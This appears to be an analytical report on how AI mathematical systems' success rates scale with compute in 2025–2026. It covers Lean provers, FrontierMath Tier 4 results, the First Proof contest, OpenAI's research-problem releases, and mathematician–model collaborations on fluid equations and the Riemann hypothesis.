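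Almost all of Axiom Math's own mathematicians failed to solve A6, a number theory problem. One of them had the right idea but couldn't finish the proof. AxiomProver completed a proof in 259 minutes, using a clumsy calculation that Axiom Math calls brute force.

### Faster provers in 2026

LEAP's times for the 12 problems total 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports 789 minutes for a system built on Claude Opus 4.7. The two faster systems use newer models, so their shorter times don't come from better search alone. On A5, the hardest problem, LEAP used about 10 million tokens, compared with AxiomProver's 9.1 million, although the two teams may count tokens differently.

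Long time limits don't guarantee good results. Kung and colleagues let Hilbert, an older open-source prover, run for up to seven days per try, but it solved only four of the 12 problems. They suggest it may keep returning to related subgoals and redoing the work.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the number of problems it solved on PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, rose log-linearly with compute. The prover found most of its proofs in the first few hours, but a few took until the 53rd hour. It solved 580 of 660 problems with about 10 chip-days per problem, while its predecessor had solved 331 with about 18. As with AlphaProof, better training and a better search method increased the number of problems solved at every level of compute.

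Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, has since solved the whole collection:

| Date | Problems solved | Average cost per solution | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 637 of 672 | $54 | $377 |
| January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $68 | $1,012 |
| August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 | $1,469 |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that in the August run, the company first limited spending to $100 per problem, then raised the limit to $300 and $1,000 for problems still unsolved, before a final round for the last few. Going from 95% to 100% of PutnamBench solved raised the highest cost nearly fourfold but the average by only about a third. This would be expected if a few problems are much harder than the rest, though changes to the prover between runs may also have contributed. PutnamBench can't be used to test whether larger budgets would help, because no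 problems are left to solve.

### Why patience is safe in Lean

Because Lean rejects wrong proofs, a developer can let a search fail millions of times and still trust a proof that passes. This depends on a careful final check, because AlphaProof temporarily marks unfinished parts of a proof as complete during its search. Google DeepMind therefore runs every finished proof through the standard Lean software again and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three built-in axioms.

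Lean also makes it safer to save partial work, because a lemma it has accepted stays correct however many times the prover restarts. When a search reaches its depth limit, Seed-Prover 1.5 starts again with the lemmas it has already proved. LEAP shares proved lemmas between different approaches to a problem. On 30 advanced olympiad-style problems, it solved 17 with this sharing and 12 without it.

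Feedback from Lean also makes a long attempt more productive. On 30 easier problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20% when it made 128 separate attempts at each. It solved 36.6% with a single attempt that it could revise up to 20 times in response to the errors Lean reported.

### Misstated theorems and missing ideas

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Google DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalized only 60% of a sample of olympiad problems on the first try, and 33% of those in combinatorics. Seed-Prover 1.5 reports that some of its apparent solutions to Erdős problems proved only trivial or simplified versions of the problems, because the Lean statements were wrong.

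Some formalization errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum that doesn't converge, so the theorem that an infinite sum of positive terms is positive is false in Lean unless it also requires the sum to converge. A prover could search for days without finding a proof of the faulty version. If a mistake instead makes a theorem too easy, the prover may quickly find a valid but worthless proof. AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement, which helps when the statement is false but not when it is too easy.

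Lean also can't check whether a correct step is useful. LEAP normally has a language model review each proposed set of lemmas and reject those that don't make the problem easier. When Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer, LEAP failed A5 in all eight tries. In one failed run, it expanded the definitions in a goal and then reversed the expansion, which produced a lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted every step, and LEAP repeated this cycle until its budget ran out.

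## Success on research problems as budgets grow

Formal provers have mostly worked on exam problems that people had already solved. In 2026, AI systems also answered hundreds of research questions, but developers rarely published a success rate at more than one budget. The FrontierMath benchmark provides the closest thing to a curve of success rate against budget, because Epoch AI has run several models on it at different settings.

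### One model at several settings

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems until June 2026 and now has 43, two of which are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take several days. A model being tested can run Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can grade it.

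Each attempt has a limit of a million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, and the model must answer once it has used 660,000. At 50 tokens a second, writing a million tokens would take 5.6 hours. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Earlier scores may therefore understate what longer runs could have achieved.

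GPT-5.2 has results at four settings. Ullah, writing for the news site AIgazine, lists these scores on the 48 private problems of the old version:

| Setting | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7 | 14.6% |
| High | 7 | 14.6% |
| Extra high | 8 | 16.7% |
| Pro | 14 | 29.2% |

The three ordinary settings (medium, high and extra-high) score almost the same, while Pro scores nearly twice as high. But grading changes alone could produce differences as large as those between the ordinary settings. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Pro solved 15 problems and that, after finding faults in two problems, Epoch AI gave the high setting two more correct answers and the medium and extra-high settings one more each.

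The jump to Pro doesn't isolate the effect of extra thinking either. Epoch AI ran Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its own test program kept timing out. Other models it had tested through their websites could search the web, so Pro may have had that help too. Without token counts, we also can't calculate how fast the score rises with tokens.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems in one run. Ten runs of ordinary GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort also solved 38%, counting a problem as solved if any run got it right. Repetition could therefore match the more expensive setting, as the geometric baseline would suggest. However, picking the right answer from the ten runs required already knowing it, while Pro had to settle on one answer per problem.

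Repeated runs also show that difficulty varies widely between problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight in total, so it solved four of them both times. If all 48 problems had been equally hard, two such runs would on average have had less than one solved problem in common and solved about 11 in total. GPT-5 Pro was evidently fairly reliable on a few problems and had almost no chance on most of the others. When difficulty is this uneven, the average success rate rises slowly with more tries.

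### A ceiling that disappeared

When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, the models it had tried had solved only 20 of the 48 problems between them, counting every run. More attempts were adding very little, and the share solved seemed to have a ceiling of around 40%.

Part of the ceiling came from errors in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, so 19 of the original 50 were flawed. A model can't score on a problem with a wrong answer key, however long it reasons. Digital Applied (2026) notes that scores rose across the board after the update, while the ranking of models stayed similar. GPT-5.2 scores 32% on the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, about double its score at the extra-high setting on the old one.

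Newer models removed the rest. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* collects Epoch AI's results on the corrected problems, using each model's best setting:

| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | High | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Max | 56.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | 100% |

OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and GPT-6.1 Sol got its perfect score at the end of September 2026. The million-token limit still applied to the corrected version, so runs lasting days can't explain the rise. Newer models may have used more of the tokens they were allowed, but most of the improvement probably came from training.

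GPT-6 Astra scored best at medium effort, but this is weak evidence against longer thinking, because Astra missed only one of 41 problems and higher settings had almost no room to do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the highest score across effort settings, so it doesn't show how the score changes with effort. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* says that Astra scored about 83% with no written reasoning, but the blog may have confused it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.0% in OpenAI's table.

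Getting the answer right is also easier than proving it. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, told Epoch AI that the solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The writer of another problem thought models failed it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it.

### First Proof asks for the whole argument

First Proof requires a complete proof for each of its ten questions. The first round, in February 2026, was a loosely controlled pilot. The Sociable reports that publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, and that experts judged two of them correct.

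OpenAI's internal models did better in what the same report describes as a weeklong sprint with human mathematicians. The company initially thought six of the proofs were likely correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* gives the revised figure as at least five, after experts found one of the submissions OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

The difference between two and five correct proofs could come from a better model, a week of computing, or the people involved. First Proof's rules don't allow people to contribute mathematical ideas, but OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model during the work and chose between attempts. OpenAI points out that at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before their authors solved them. Five correct proofs was therefore a substantial result, however the model reached them.

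The organisers tightened the rules for the second round in June. They accepted only publicly available models, collected problems from a wide range of fields and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the terms. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes how 30 mathematicians spent two days at Harvard grading the answers. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which is roughly the standard for a journal to accept a paper with small revisions.

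ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best system, IMProofBench, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. The totals are ranges because some proofs were borderline. IMProofBench was built around the same ChatGPT model, but could use a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when that model made no progress. All four systems together also solved six or seven, so the other three solved at most one problem that IMProofBench did not.

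The council's lead of about two problems over the plain model is consistent with what refinement pipelines achieved on olympiad proofs. It doesn't show the effect of time alone, because the council added differently trained models and more checking as well as more computing. With only ten questions, a difference of two could be luck. The same caution applies to the improvement since February, when public models got two right on a different set of questions.

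### The unit distance conjecture

Unlike First Proof's questions, the unit distance problem had no known answer when OpenAI's model attempted it.

A square grid of n points with spacing 1 has about 2n pairs of points at distance exactly 1. We can get more pairs by shrinking the grid so that some longer distance becomes 1. For instance, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 8n pairs.

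Better choices of distance give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many values of n for which n points can have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. OpenAI reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. That exponent is tiny (n^0.014 is still only about 25 when n is 10^100), but it stays fixed as n grows, which contradicts the conjecture that it must shrink toward zero.

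The construction builds on the grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more pairs at the same distance. Number theorists knew the tools for showing that suitable systems exist, but hadn't expected them to matter for this question.

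Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that even the few people who looked for a counterexample would probably not have followed such a difficult and tedious path without a hint of success. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who co-wrote a companion paper, said AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

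### A success rate measured after the proof

After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and published a chart of their success rates. The chart is important because the record on research problems contains few success rates at several budgets. However, OpenAI's announcement presents the results only as an image. The text doesn't give the rates, the budgets, the units on the axes or the number of runs, and it doesn't describe the shape of the curve, so readers can't calculate a slope from it.

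The shape of the curve would bear directly on the dispute. A much steeper rise than the geometric baseline would suggest a threshold, and levelling off well below 100% would suggest that some runs get stuck permanently.

The number of runs would also matter. A model with a 14% chance of success on each run would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A chart could therefore show no successes at a small budget and then a sudden rise, even if the true success rate rose gradually.

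Choosing the problem after the model had solved it biases the results in a way that more runs can't correct. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 open problems once each, and its model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems and no chance of solving the rest. The laboratory should expect about one success. If it then retests the solved problem many times, it will correctly measure a 10% success rate on that problem, but the average over the original list is 1%. With more compute, the success rate on the retested problem might rise to 100% while the rate on ninety of the others stayed at zero.

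OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this kind of selection did take place. Knowing the answer could also have made the later runs easier. If the model was told to find a disproof, for example, it didn't have to work out whether the conjecture was true.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The October 2026 release is a much better guide to how often one of these systems succeeds, because OpenAI disclosed the number of problems it had tried. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues, writing on 10 October, four days after the release, broke down the results:

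- OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234.
- For another 27%, or about 100, it had solved special cases.
- 42%, or about 156, came with a complete proof in Lean.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The success rate depends on which results we count. It is 5.9% of the problems tried if we count only full solutions, and 3.9% if we count only results with a complete Lean proof. The Lean figure reflects timing as much as correctness, since OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. Withdrawals could also rise as mathematicians read the remaining results. Lean had checked the formal proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed across the whole release that the formal statements matched the original problems.

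Leech and colleagues contrast the October success rate of 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop is much more likely to reflect a different list of problems than a worse model. They also report that the 372 solved problems include 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AIs. The model therefore solved at least 18% of the top-500 problems it tried, but at most about 8% of the others.

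Famous problems are unlikely to be easier. OpenAI may have spent more on them, or their larger literature may have given the model more to build on. An AI ranking might also be biased toward problems that AIs know a lot about. In any case, a single average for 4,000 problems hides large differences between them.

The most important result in the release is weak evidence about three-hour runs. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. In October OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, this ruled out an eighth of the strip where they could lie on each side. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing region along each edge.

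The proof is 199 pages long and Lean accepted it. The formal statement is only nine lines, so a mistranslation is unlikely. But OpenAI produced the proof outside its standard procedure, so it shouldn't count as an ordinary success when estimating the 9.3% rate.

### What an average over successes leaves out

The three-hour average covers only problems on which the model succeeded. Very different situations could produce the same average and the same number of results, as these invented cases for a list of 4,000 problems show:

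| What the problems are like | Time limit | Solved | Average time per success | Solved if the limit doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 1.6% chance of being solved in every hour | 6 hours | About 370 | About 3 hours | About 700 |
| 372 take 3 hours on average, and the rest are impossible | 30 hours | 372 | 3 hours | 372 |
| 372 need a minimum time spread evenly up to 6 hours, and 1,000 more need 6 to 12 hours | 6 hours | 372 | 3 hours | 1,372 |

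In the first case, successes arrive at a nearly steady rate until the time runs out, so the average solution time is about half the limit. That average depends more on when OpenAI would have stopped the runs than on how hard the problems are. In the second case, the model has already solved everything it can by the limit. In the third, many more solutions would come soon after the limit.

The total time per result differs just as much. Including failed attempts, it is about 62 hours in the first and third cases and nearly 300 in the second. These cases aren't meant to be realistic, but they show that one success rate and one average time give only a single point on the curve, which isn't enough to tell how success would change with a larger budget.

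The ten proofs that OpenAI published in August are harder still to interpret, because it didn't publish the number of failures. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes wording from OpenAI suggesting that its $2,000 figure covers all ten proofs, or about $200 each.

Understanding AI notes that, according to Noam Brown, OpenAI also tried problems it didn't solve, including the Millennium problems, and guesses that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. At those rates, OpenAI would have tried 200 to 1,000 problems to get ten successes. If each failure also cost $200, each proof would have cost $4,000 to $20,000 in total. That is still cheap for a result in mathematics, but 20 to 100 times the advertised price.

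A list that someone else drew up in advance gives a fairer test, since the laboratory can't drop the problems it failed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes, as a crude measure, counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as the Millennium problems and the mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems. Epoch AI has its own list of unsolved questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems. In August, Understanding AI counted three of the 50 as solved by AI systems, mostly among the less interesting ones. But a count of solutions doesn't include the compute used in each attempt.

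### How the three views read this record

Two results fit the view that success rises slowly as budgets grow. The first is that ten ordinary GPT-5.4 runs matched one Pro run. The second comes from FrontierMath: Open Problems, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch AI first tested it. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that it later solved one, and the mathematician who had contributed the problem confirmed the solution. We'd expect an early failure followed by a success if each attempt has a small chance of succeeding, though the later attempt may have differed in other ways. Neither result shows how quickly success on research problems rises with budget.

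GPT-5.2 solved only one more problem at extra-high effort than at medium, which gives the plateau view some support. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve in October could also support it, but only if the model had enough time on them for its progress to stop. The FrontierMath results have weakened any stronger version of the view, because the apparent ceiling for language models in general turned out to depend on which models Epoch AI had tested and on errors in the problems.

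The threshold view has the most striking successes, but a proof from a long run supports it only if shorter runs fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same open problem as GPT-5.4 Pro using about 250,000 tokens, which would take 83 minutes to write at 50 tokens a second. The problem evidently didn't need days of connected thought, even though mathematicians hadn't solved it.

First Proof provides somewhat better evidence that persistence matters. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, told Howlett that in one case an AI completed a strategy that the mathematicians who wrote the problem had identified but found too tedious to pursue. The difficulty was in carrying out the strategy, and Hasan and colleagues' formula predicts that a longer attempt should help with that. Researchers would still need runs at several budgets to tell whether success takes a minimum amount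 of time or just becomes steadily more likely with more time.

OpenAI could test this on its October list by rerunning failures instead of successes. If it picked 200 of the unsolved problems at random and doubled the time limit, it should expect about 18 new solutions in the first invented case above, none in the second and about 55 in the third. Those numbers differ enough that one rerun of each problem would distinguish the three cases.

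## Mathematicians working with models over many sessions

Some of the best-known proofs of 2026 came from a mathematician working with a model for weeks or months, reading what it produced and deciding what it should try next. These collaborations solved extremely hard problems, but it's much harder to tell what the computing contributed than when a laboratory reruns failed problems. Nobody guides the model in those reruns, so a change in the success rate comes from the amount of computing or from luck.

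### Two hints on an olympiad problem

Wu and colleagues published an early example in December 2025, though their sessions concern a contest problem. GPT-5 found the answer to the olympiad's grid problem only after a person suggested trying small cases and then looking at perfect squares.

The correct answer was already public, which made it easier to steer GPT-5. Anyone who knew the answer could reject a wrong one without finding the flaw in GPT-5's reasoning, and could see that a hint about perfect squares was worth giving. On an open problem, the person has to judge whether an approach is promising without knowing the answer.

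### A year on the equations of fluid flow

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year studying whether smooth fluid flows can break down. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster took up Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which uses an outside force to make the equations fail. He worked on it with Alpöge and several language models. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex throughout, and Astra only to write up and audit their arguments.

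People supplied the main direction, which was to extend the earlier work to smooth forces. The pair first did this for simpler equations that describe fluid seeping through a porous material. Progress was slow for most of the year, but on 15 August 2026 they obtained proofs for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by differences in density. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, says that getting the details right took "plenty of LLM iteration".

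Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. It passed the Lean check on 22 August, a week after it was obtained. The pair then spent 16 days trying to understand the argument and make it readable. They posted their results late on 7 September, during the dispute with OpenAI over credit, and Buckmaster still described the Euler write-up as "AI slop".

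We can't convert that year into hours of model time. Much of the year went into working through the literature and improving preliminary results. The models also changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't exist when the work began. The sudden progress in August could have come from better models, the groundwork, or both.

The next target was to show that flows can break down without an outside force. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, on the blog What's new, described a wide expectation that they could. Scientific American reported more cautiously that the method relied so heavily on the force that it might not work without one. Buckmaster thought an unfinished result on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction suggested a path to the Euler equations without a force.

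Terence Tao reported that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu proved the same for the Euler equations, and both proofs have computer-checkable versions. The ten weeks between the September and November releases are again elapsed time, which includes human work as well as computing.

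### From a failed attempt to the Riemann hypothesis

In August, an Anthropic employee set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis with almost no mathematical guidance. MindStudio reports that Jared Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, asked for a genuine attempt and then mostly sent encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, it unintentionally produced a different result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis is no closer to a solution.

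Alpöge's successful attempt drew on work from a competing laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates the proof from OpenAI's results of 6 October to 16 November, 41 days later. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, describes a collaboration lasting months. These accounts can both be right, because Alpöge and Claude were already working together on mathematics before October.

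One of OpenAI's October results ruled out Siegel zeros, a troublesome kind of exception to a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge recognised its argument as a partial version of one by Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses functions with repeated zeros, which can be detected by taking a derivative. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, and OpenAI's argument does not use repeated zeros.

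Alpöge therefore looked for something that could do the same job for whole numbers. He found a simpler setting in which two different ideas might work together, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. They settled on a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

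Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later part of the proof. People can't reliably catch errors in steps they can't follow, so the final argument depended on Lean for verification.

Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge had already accepted criticism of a hurried write-up of an August result about the six-dimensional sphere. One specialist repeated the computations to convince himself that the result was true, and a mathematician at OpenAI formally proved a version of it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge released only the Lean code.

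That code is about 17 million lines long, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Separately written tools confirmed that the proof's conclusion matched the accepted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. An independent rebuild reproduced the exported proof exactly, and several checking programs accepted it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as having "full confidence" in the proof.

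The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, objects that no person understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The checks largely resolve the second objection, but not the first. Without a readable account, it's also hard to tell which of Alpöge's choices the proof needed. He suspects that some were poor, and he expects shorter arguments to follow.

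OpenAI's proof about Siegel zeros had just been simplified in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a simpler version through conversations with Astra, adding that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used models to reduce the proof to three pages. A first proof can therefore be much longer, and take much more computing, than the problem requires.

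### Why collaborations don't fit on an accuracy curve

A budget curve compares runs that differ only in how much computing they get, whereas in a collaboration the person changes the task along the way. A useful suggestion works like the proof sketches in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, which raised Opus's success rate without a larger budget. Alpöge's comparison with Stepanov's argument was such a sketch, but he had to find it himself and couldn't know that it would work.

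A small calculation shows how much a hint can distort the curve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a workable strategy in each block of computing, and always completes the proof once it has one. Ten blocks succeed 9.6% of the time. If a mathematician suggests an area where the chance is 30% per block, ten blocks succeed 97% of the time. The same thing can happen when the model's own chance is much lower:

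| Chance per block without guidance | Success after 10 blocks without guidance | Success after 10 blocks with guidance | Blocks needed to match this without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 97% | About 355 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 97% | About 3,600 |
| 0 | 0% | 97% | No number is enough |

We couldn't tell from the guided run alone whether guidance had replaced a few hundred blocks of searching or done something that no amount of searching would have done.

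The savings multiply when a proof needs several good choices in a row. If it needs three, each among ten directions, a model that gets feedback only at the end might have to try 1,000 combinations. If a person can recognise the right direction at each stage, 30 trials are enough. Buckmaster and Alpöge's simpler equations may have helped in this way, because each success suggested the general approach was sound before they moved on to a harder case.

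Mathematicians also abandon failed approaches. Fresh starts helped Muse Spark 1.2 but not Opus, so a mathematician who drops a bad approach and starts over could improve some models' results without contributing any new mathematics. Accounts of collaborations rarely include the abandoned attempts needed to measure this effect.

The person also decides when to stop. In a controlled test, the experimenter sets a budget in advance and counts a run without a proof as a failure. Buckmaster and Alpöge could keep going through a slow year, and if they had given up in July, there would have been no September announcement to analyse. The length of a successful collaboration depends partly on when the idea came, so it isn't a budget set in advance.

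Even the computing is hard to add up. Alpöge used ideas from OpenAI's October release, so a full count might include the runs that produced them. Those ideas also came with human explanation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had explained OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis by 19 October. Counting only Alpöge's sessions with Claude would leave out all of this, but once earlier work is included, there is no obvious place to stop.

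### Decisive direction or saved computing

Marcus argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, and quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy's remark that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The August attempt gives this argument some support, since Claude was asked directly to prove the hypothesis and was given plenty of encouragement, but didn't find the route that Alpöge later took.

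That comparison is seriously flawed because OpenAI's October results weren't available in August, and Anthropic may have been using a different model by November. A fairer test would give the November model the same October papers and the statement of the hypothesis, then let someone like Sumner encourage it for 41 days. Alpöge's direction would look much more important if the model failed repeatedly, and more like a way to greatly reduce the computing needed if it succeeded once in fifty tries.

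Work on the Euler equations provides better evidence that people mainly reduced the computing needed. OpenAI's agents reached their own major result about the equations by a different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, so a model didn't need a mathematician to lead it along the pair's route. OpenAI's staff still chose the question and organised the agents.

Those two cases suggest different conclusions, perhaps because they are different kinds of problem. Expert guidance was probably a shortcut on the Euler equations. For the Riemann hypothesis, there is too little evidence to say whether the model could have reached the same point without guidance, given a realistic amount of extra computing.

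The change in how much help models need is clearest on the olympiad grid problem, because the problem stayed the same. GPT-5 needed hints in 2025, but by May 2026 Wu and colleagues' GPT-5.5 system had solved it without human guidance. In that system, one copy of the model decided when to abandon a plan, which is part of what a human collaborator does, so we can't credit the whole change to a better model.

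By July 2026, choosing the question could already be a large part of the human contribution to research problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. He thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem, and Fable for working during the World Cup final. A counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof, so this result also needed less human help with verification.

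In the later collaborations, people gave more advanced help than "try small cases". Buckmaster and Alpöge chose a research programme, and Alpöge saw a connection between OpenAI's argument and an older proof. But the problems were also far harder than an olympiad question, so this doesn't mean that models needed more help than before. At the end of the Riemann proof, the model was working in an area that its human collaborator didn't know well, and he still had to learn the mathematics after Lean had accepted the proof.
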